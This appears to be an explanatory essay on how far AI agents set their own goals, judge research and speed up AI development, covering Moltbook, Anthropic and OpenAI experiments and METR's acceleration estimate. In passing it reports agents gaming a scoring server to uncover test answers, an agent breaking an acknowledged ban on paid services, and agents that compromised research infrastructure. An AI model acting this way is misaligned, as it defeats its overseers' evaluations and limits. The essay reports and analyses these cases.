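Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that Elon Musk called "the very early stages of the singularity", opened on 28 January 2026. Security researchers later found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that anyone could post as any agent. People may therefore have directed or written the posts in which, within days of the opening, agents apparently founded a religion around crustaceans, wrote manifestos against humanity and started inventing a private language.

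Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. Most agents ran on software that woke them at a regular interval, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which breaks the rhythm. Li therefore took the gaps between each agent's posts and divided their standard deviation by their mean:

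- Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 8 hours give about 0.35. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous.
- Three gaps of six minutes and one of 19.7 hours give about 1.7. Li classed agents above 1 as human-influenced.

Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as mixed. Li also traced six viral phenomena, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

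The 15.3% is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on schedule may decide not to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, its score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time would score about 0.7 and count as mixed, even if no human ever intervened. Random skipping can't push the score above 1, so it doesn't explain the 54.8%. But an agent that posts in bursts when certain topics come up could score above 1 without human involvement.

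Li's main check uses a security breach that took the site offline for about 44 hours and logged every agent out. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were running them. But every agent needed its owner to log it back in, so a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not necessarily that the owner wrote the posts. Promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the text had no significant association with timing.

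Other studies of the site either treated its accounts as AI agents or left open whether they were. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes a network "populated exclusively by autonomous AI agents", yet attributes a daytime rise in posts to the time zones of the people who start the agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes, but didn't check that the accounts were non-human. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) couldn't verify this.

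Even perfect timing data wouldn't show who set an agent's goals. An owner can tell an agent once to promote a cryptocurrency, and the agent will then do so every four hours without further help. By Li's measure, that agent is autonomous. Owners also wrote a personality file for each agent, and the site supplied another file with suggestions about what to do. Posts that followed the site's suggestions got 4.9 times as much engagement as the others.

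### Sub-goals and final goals

Distinguishing sub-goals from final goals resolves much of the dispute about self-directed agents. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a sub-goal because it helps achieve something else. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the agent drop the goal. If the publication had already paid, the dot would have had no reason to send an invoice, so sending it was a sub-goal.

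| Case | What the agent chose | Where the broader goal came from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code session | Most of the execution and some of the plan | The user's request |
| The forgotten invoice | To deal with this invoice now | The user's interest in being paid, and OpenAI's design, which has dots look for ways to help |
| The island | Bowling, towers, pictures | Training, the prompts to continue and, in most runs, the personality file |
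| Moltbook | At least some of the wording, and which posts to answer | The owner's prompts and personality file, the site's suggestions, and training |

Agents choose sub-goals freely and often well (middle column), but in each of these cases the final goal came from a person or from training (right-hand column). People who say that agents already set their own goals usually mean sub-goals, while those who say that humans set them usually mean final goals, so both can be correct. Even when models write their own training puzzles, people decide what earns a reward.

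A goal that comes from training may be one that nobody chose. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, but the resulting tendencies may surprise them. Nobody at Anthropic had to decide that Claude should bowl, for example. If an agent ever did pursue a final goal that no person wanted, training would be the most likely source, and a study of who typed which instructions wouldn't detect it.

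### When the human goal is too vague

The distinction between goals and sub-goals works well for an invoice, but less well for a request like "grow my newsletter". An agent could do that by writing better articles, picking fights with famous people or giving away headphones. These are technically sub-goals, but they lead to such different newsletters that whoever picks one has largely decided what the newsletter is for. The longer the agent works alone, the more of these choices it makes.

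A clear goal can still leave the agent a lot of freedom. Anthropic's autonomy study found agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, and a model rated their independence at 7.7 out of 10 on average, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Such an agent may choose every trade, but its owner can easily check whether it made a profit. With the newsletter, the owner may not know what they wanted until they see something they dislike.

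There's good evidence that people give vague instructions. Shao and colleagues rated how precisely users phrased their requests, and most were towards the vague end. In 41% of conversations, users asked for the whole result at once without breaking the work into steps. About half of all conversations ran into difficulty, and in 42% of those the model misread what the user wanted because the request was underspecified. So in about a fifth of all conversations, the AI filled a gap wrongly and the user noticed. The researchers couldn't count the wrong guesses that users didn't notice.

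However, people take more care when more is at stake. Shao and colleagues found that requests were about 21% more specific for high-stakes tasks than for trivial ones, and conversations were nearly twice as long. In the coding sessions, Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and only 5 for novices, and precise directions were one of the signs that marked a user as an expert. So the people who delegated the most per prompt also tended to be clear about what they wanted. But 12 actions may take only a few minutes, while the worry is about agents that work for days.

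Even a clear instruction can get lost over longer periods. The agent in Rank and colleagues' benchmark acknowledged a ban on paid AI services and broke it hours later, while still pursuing the goal it had been given. In a more serious case, the agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July also went beyond what people wanted. Both cases come from AI development, but agents that manage invoices or newsletters for months also have limited memories.

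People can correct an agent's choices only if they see them, and seeing them is getting harder. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to keep track of the agents instead. These tools help, but someone has to decide in advance what they should flag, so they can miss choices that nobody anticipated.

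## Can agents judge which research is worth doing?

A company can hand the whole cycle of AI research to agents only if they can both choose and solve problems. Otherwise, however fast the agents work, research stops after each project until a person picks the next one. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's measured work in August, but at that automation level a person still makes the request. Even with a standing goal such as "make training cheaper", an agent would have to choose hundreds of smaller problems over several months, and poor choices could waste the budget however well it wrote the code.

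Anthropic uses "research judgment", or "taste", to mean choosing which problems matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Most experiments so far have tested how agents handle results and dead ends on a problem that a person chose, and very few have let agents choose the problem.

### Picking the next step in a stalled session

For its June essay, Anthropic tested judgment in everyday research. It used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher took a step that sent the session off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had proposed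 the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

The model's 64% score doesn't mean that it has better judgment than the researcher, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If these rates held for all decisions, the model would win more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's choices had room for improvement. For researchers at a leading AI company, the share is presumably lower.

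Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased, and the result is somewhat reassuring, because a judge that simply preferred Claude's proposals would have preferred them there too. But the judge's information included the outcome of the researcher's step, which was bad in the first set and good in the second, while nobody ever carried out the model's step. This hindsight probably made the 64% too high and the 20% too low, because an untried plan looks better next to a known failure and worse next to a known success.

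Both models faced the same 129 moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone. But with so few moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

A model that gives good advice at the start of a detour would be very useful, but researchers don't know in advance which of their steps are detours. The test also starts after the most important choice, since someone at Anthropic had already decided that the crashing run was worth investigating.

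### Nine agents and a single score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April in which agents had much more freedom. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This task stands in for supervising AI that is smarter than humans, which people may have to do later.

The experiment measured the share of the "performance gap" that a training method recovers:

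gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong student would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the student to 65% recovers 5 points of the 20-point gap, or a quarter of it.

In the real experiment, the models had to learn which of two chat responses people prefer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings on a forum and sending results to a server for scoring. They recovered 97% in five days. In the invented example, the humans would score 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

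The agents worked for 800 cumulative hours, far more than two people can work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing and model use. They could also ask for a score as often as they liked. So the comparison doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher than a person hour for hour. But the agents cost only $22 an hour, so they didn't need to be better hour for hour to be useful.

People chose the problem and the scoring method. Anthropic says it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation because a single number measures success. People also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's inner workings) or giving some training examples more weight. Without these vague hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much of the gap as the two researchers did, compared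 with more than four times with them. Replacing the hints with a long list of specific ideas written by Claude made the results much worse, partly because Claude's ideas also clustered around a few directions.

The agents' best method also worked on new kinds of data, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their set-up partly explains this result, and they tried only one idea. But they also observe that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

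Some agents cheated as well. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit everything and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. The team disqualified the cheating it found, but none of its members had predicted these tricks.

Wen and colleagues found that agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and they conclude that human taste would have ruled out some good ideas. An agent can make up for poor taste by trying a great many ideas if each one is easy to test and the score is reliable.

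In a later study, Anthropic had Claude reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This time the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had developed them on. Claude Sonnet 5 also spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap between that version's safety score and a perfect one. Anthropic's full training closed 72% of the gap in the released Opus 4.8. The April failure doesn't look like a general barrier to using agents' ideas on large models, though Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

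Claude was less original in choosing methods. For sycophancy, 98% of its proposals used the same published technique. Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers, but they had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their proposals. People again chose the problems and the benchmarks.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Much AI research has no single score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

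The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics chips and full web access. The authors scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

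The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. When the research team surveyed its collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered a question about this wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled the team's own early approaches.

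When those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents stopped exploring early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent tried six approaches, mostly on small or artificially altered data, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a better approach, it wrote a paper arguing that none of the signals inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

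An AI reviewer that could see only the finished draft never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments, as they needed to. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which the agents had known about from the start.

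Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when their own experiments contradicted them. However, the agents couldn't work out what to do next after recognising a negative result.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. No person attempted the same questions in six days, so the study compares one week of agents' work with several months of human work. Some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Still, scores this low are unlikely to come from bias alone, and the AI reviewer also rejected every draft.

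Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, in case the first harness had held Claude back. This agent found a real-world dataset, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and contributed nothing new. These results may not hold for the best models at the end of 2026, and the team plans to test more papers, also using Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

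### Famous problems, unfamiliar methods

Agents have done far better in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where they have solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. These results are the best evidence that AI can choose a good approach, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a good problem, because people had posed the problems.

| Result in 2026 | Where the problem came from | What AI did |
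|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture, May | The mathematician Paul Erdős | Disproved it while OpenAI was evaluating a new model |
| Ten results, August | Problems on which the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade | Produced the arguments, which people then wrote up with the model |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September | The Millennium Prize list | Solved the problem |
| 372 open problems, October | A set of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model | Solved under 10% of the set |
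| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | Two computer scientists, in 1999 | Refuted it, separately at OpenAI and Anthropic |

People did little once the AI had a problem to solve. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the mathematical arguments for the August results, using tokens worth roughly $2,000 in total. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October solutions came from one prompt to one agent.

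One of the October results used an impressive choice of method. The problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that the answer is at least five. OpenAI's model raised that minimum to six by proving that any five-colouring of the plane would imply a more orderly kind of five-colouring, and that no five-colouring of the orderly kind exists. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, writes that he had expected the model to have found a bigger network instead. Mathematicians had studied orderly colourings before, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all colourings.

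Gasarch (2026) writes in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that probably 99% of all theorems use known mathematics, in reply to the objection that AI only recombines mathematics that people already know.

The clearest case of an AI working without people is a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for *n* variables and some fixed *c* above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work by a constant factor. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm whose number of steps has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic released its own refutation soon after. 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪*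 (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's paper credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human intervention and lists Claude as the only author.

Humans chose the problem, even if none intervened in finding the algorithm. The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had posed it 27 years earlier, and hundreds of later papers had assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a refutation would clearly matter. A researcher who thinks of a new question doesn't have that kind of evidence of its importance.

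Failed attempts are also easier to discard in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *Open No More* (2026) that it solved fewer than one in ten. That is an impressive result when a program can check the proofs. In AI research, a bad paper can look much like a good one, so a person might have to read ten papers to find one that works.

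People can also keep an agent working on a problem. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. It didn't prove the hypothesis but found a new lower bound. Sumner contributed very little to the mathematics, since a timer could have given the second instruction, but he chose the problem and decided that it deserved another attempt.

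In March 2026, before any of these results, OpenAI hosted a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. According to the company's summary, they said that frontier research still depended on human judgment, creativity and careful goal-setting. The plane-colouring proof is a strong reason to doubt the claim about creativity, but the claim about goal-setting has held up better because people had already judged the agents' goals worthwhile.

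### When agents choose the question

Anthropic (2026) argued in a February roundup that tests of AI would have to move from solving problems to working out which ones to solve. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes such a test from October, in which agents came up with their own research questions and wrote five papers. Two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then reviewed each paper twice.

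Gemini judged all five good enough for a workshop, a smaller and less selective event than a main conference. Muse's reviews were harsher, and it would have accepted none for a main conference. Both gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty. The questions themselves averaged 3.2 out of 5 from one reviewer and 3.4 from the other. In all but one of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design.

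These agents carried out their research competently but tended to ask questions with unsurprising answers. Similarly, agents in the weak-to-strong experiment converged on a few familiar ideas unless people pointed them in different directions. But there were only five papers, and AI reviewers may share the agents' weaknesses in taste.

### Does most progress need good judgment?

Anthropic has two answers to the claim that poor judgment will hold AI back. The first, which Clark also gives, is that AI research rarely depends on brilliant choices. Ideas like the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks.

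The weak-to-strong experiment supports this answer for problems with a reliable score and cheap tests. The value of taste depends heavily on the cost of each test. Suppose one in 20 of an agent's ideas works, and one in five of an expert's. At $20 a test, the agent spends $400 per success and the expert $100, a difference a company would hardly notice. At $1 million a test, the agent spends $20 million and the expert $5 million. Companies can keep costs down by testing ideas on small models first, but one method looked excellent on a small model and then failed to help Claude Sonnet 4.

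The shadow evaluations are evidence against the first answer, because the agents failed at choosing suitable data and at giving up on a bad plan, not for lack of an idea as big as the Transformer. Fixing what breaks also takes judgment, since someone has to notice when the fixes aren't working. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on this kind of open-ended research and how much consists of raising a known score. If it's mostly raising a known score, the failures they found matter much less.

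Even if Anthropic is right about incremental progress, agents may still need people to direct them. The evidence fits Anthropic's more modest claim that each person could steer far more work. The shadow agents had sensible first ideas and did all the engineering, so a supervisor who checked their work once a day might have stopped the tables agent from giving up on the second day. Progress could speed up a great deal with people still choosing the problems, though Lambert, in his argument about "lossy self-improvement", disputes how far the gains would compound.

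### Could models learn judgment?

Anthropic's second answer is that models may acquire research taste, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test is the most direct evidence for this, despite the problems with the judge. Kirgis and colleagues also found that agents did better when they reasoned for longer. In trial runs without reasoning, Opus 4.8 only skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. But it failed to explore and start over in the same ways with or without reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol had largely the same failures. After the trial runs, the team asked the newer Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had drawn broad conclusions from tiny experiments.

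Models learn fastest when training can reward the right behaviour, and good judgment is hard to reward. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing, and nobody learns what would have happened with the alternatives. AI reviewers could provide faster feedback. A company might train agents to satisfy the reviewer in the shadow evaluations, since it rejected every bad draft. But both papers were bad, so the evaluations don't show whether it would accept a good one. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Agents trained on such verdicts might learn to look for the most lenient reviewer.

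Rubrics written for a particular research problem might work better. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests this idea by having Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a follow-up to an existing scientific paper. The original paper's author reads the three follow-ups without knowing which model wrote which, and the researchers check whether rubrics written beforehand match the author's verdict. They can then add any weakness that the author noticed and the rubric missed. If the rubrics prove reliable, companies could use them to train agents to carry out a research project well. But a person still sets each follow-up's direction, so training on the rubrics wouldn't teach an agent which direction to choose.

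## Is AI development speeding up, and is AI the cause?

AI research can get faster even if people still choose every problem, so judging its pace requires separate evidence. To show that AI is speeding up AI development, researchers must measure how fast models improved before and after agents took over much of the work, which is hard. They then have the harder task of ruling out other explanations, such as more chips or staff.

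### Two public yardsticks

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has models try the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If a model solves 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 10% of forty-hour tasks, its horizon at 50% reliability is four hours. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains.

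Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a version of METR's test with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 were longer software tasks, and seven were complex AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. The 97 software tasks came from a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

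METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. The same post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets.

The test is nearly too easy to measure the best models. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and Understanding AI pointed out that this made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability or to tell whether the recent acceleration was real. The estimate that surprised Cotra was similarly imprecise. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research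 were also getting harder to measure.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task and ignores the failures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and acceleration depends on the doubling time, not on whether a given horizon is 12 hours or 20. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

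The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. Models take different benchmarks, so a plain average of their scores would mislead. The index instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, which makes models comparable if the sets of benchmarks they took overlap enough. For example, if model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard one and scores 40%, the index ranks B above A even though A has the higher average.

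The best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, as the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models led for a while after that, but Anthropic's have since overtaken them.

Both yardsticks rely mostly on tasks with clear answers, and a good score on them can overstate how useful the work is. A short METR study from March, published in its *Notes*, found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. Neither yardstick measures whether a model can pick a research question worth a year's work.

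### Where a factor of 1.9 comes from

Suppose a company's best model gained 10 points a year on a capability index until October 2025, and 19 points in the year after that. The acceleration factor is the new slope divided by the old one:

acceleration factor = 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9

At the old pace, 19 points would have taken 1.9 years, so the company has made almost two years' progress in one. This doesn't mean that its models are 1.9 times as capable or that progress is still accelerating. If the company keeps gaining 19 points a year, it will have sped up only once.

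Because the data cover few models, the estimated speedup depends heavily on where the old trend is assumed to end. Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated the speedup in April using different models as the break between the old and new trends. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The later break left only two months of data for the new trend, ending in one very strong model.

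A single strong model can also look like a faster trend. In the invented case, the 19 points could be a one-off jump of 9 plus the usual 10. The following year would then bring 10 points, whereas a lasting speedup would bring 19. So the most useful data are the scores of the models that came after the jump, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic hadn't released all of those.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

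METR saw those scores. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

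| What METR estimated | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks, judged from all the evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

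Mowshowitz notes that recent additions to the data, including unreleased internal models, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks that on public models alone, one could still have argued for a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. There may also have been both a jump and a faster pace afterward. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points quite well.

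The 95% interval looks more precise than it should because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

This assumption matters because nobody can directly measure the distance between an easy benchmark and a hard one. Suppose progress used to be 10 points a year, and a model now moves in one year from the level of today's hard benchmarks to that of the next, harder set. If one reasonable method puts the two sets 19 points apart and another puts them 12 apart, progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 under the first method and 1.2 under the second, even though the model's answers are the same.

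METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and mean the real acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, and that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which leaves the top models little room to improve on them.

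Most of the METR team settled on a speedup of about 2x over the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Reports often omit the qualification "on well-specified tasks". AP (2026), for example, reported only that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is uncertain how far the speedup extends to open-ended work, where agents did badly in the shadow evaluations.

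Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster since late 2025, because even the lowest of these estimates is above 1. But the public data don't rule out a speedup of 1.1, which would hardly matter, or one of 2.9, which would be astonishing.

### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic alone decided what to redact. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

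Readers can examine the AECI graph but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR. Its judgment of about 2x and its view that AI is the main cause both rest partly on that evidence. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Some facts support METR's credibility. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

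Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the information was commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up their own work. This reason is plausible for anything that would show a rival how Anthropic got faster, but less convincing for a bare estimate of how fast its algorithms are improving. A rival could learn from such an estimate that Anthropic had found something, but not what it was.

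Publishing everything would let outsiders discuss the right evidence, but it wouldn't end the argument. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to combine it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic chose it as a warning line. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in effect since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when both of these hold:

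- The company observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- AI's automation of the research is a plausible cause of the change, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public risk report from August, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

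METR is right about this. No method described here can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's public wording presented a very uncertain estimate as a clear statement about which side of the threshold the company was on. Anthropic didn't misstate its central estimate, but it left out how close it was to the threshold.

Cotra thinks the company has now crossed the threshold, and METR's review of the August report found it plausible that the mid-July models already had. But METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If a company averaged 10 points a year but managed 12 during its best long stretch, a new pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best. A slow period before late 2025 would therefore make METR's factor too high for judging whether the company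 crossed the policy's threshold.

METR had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in February, when the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on the company's report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

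Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR said that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked that a large acceleration could come before AI fully automates research. Nine months later, METR was estimating an acceleration of this kind.

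### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than 2x, and some of the company's own counts are larger too. The figures below measure different things.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 8x | Code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day in spring 2026, compared with 2021–2024 |
| 4x | The median gain in their own output that staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview |
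| About 12x | The average speed-up in staff's own work, from informal Slack polls in October 2026 |
| About 2x | How much faster Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks |

Eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that standard economic models still imply an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone, if each line is as good and as concise as before. In the simplest kind of model, if code accounts for half of what determines a researcher's output, eight times the code multiplies that output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa's assumption about the code is a strong one, since agents can write long programs where a person would have written short ones, or build tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

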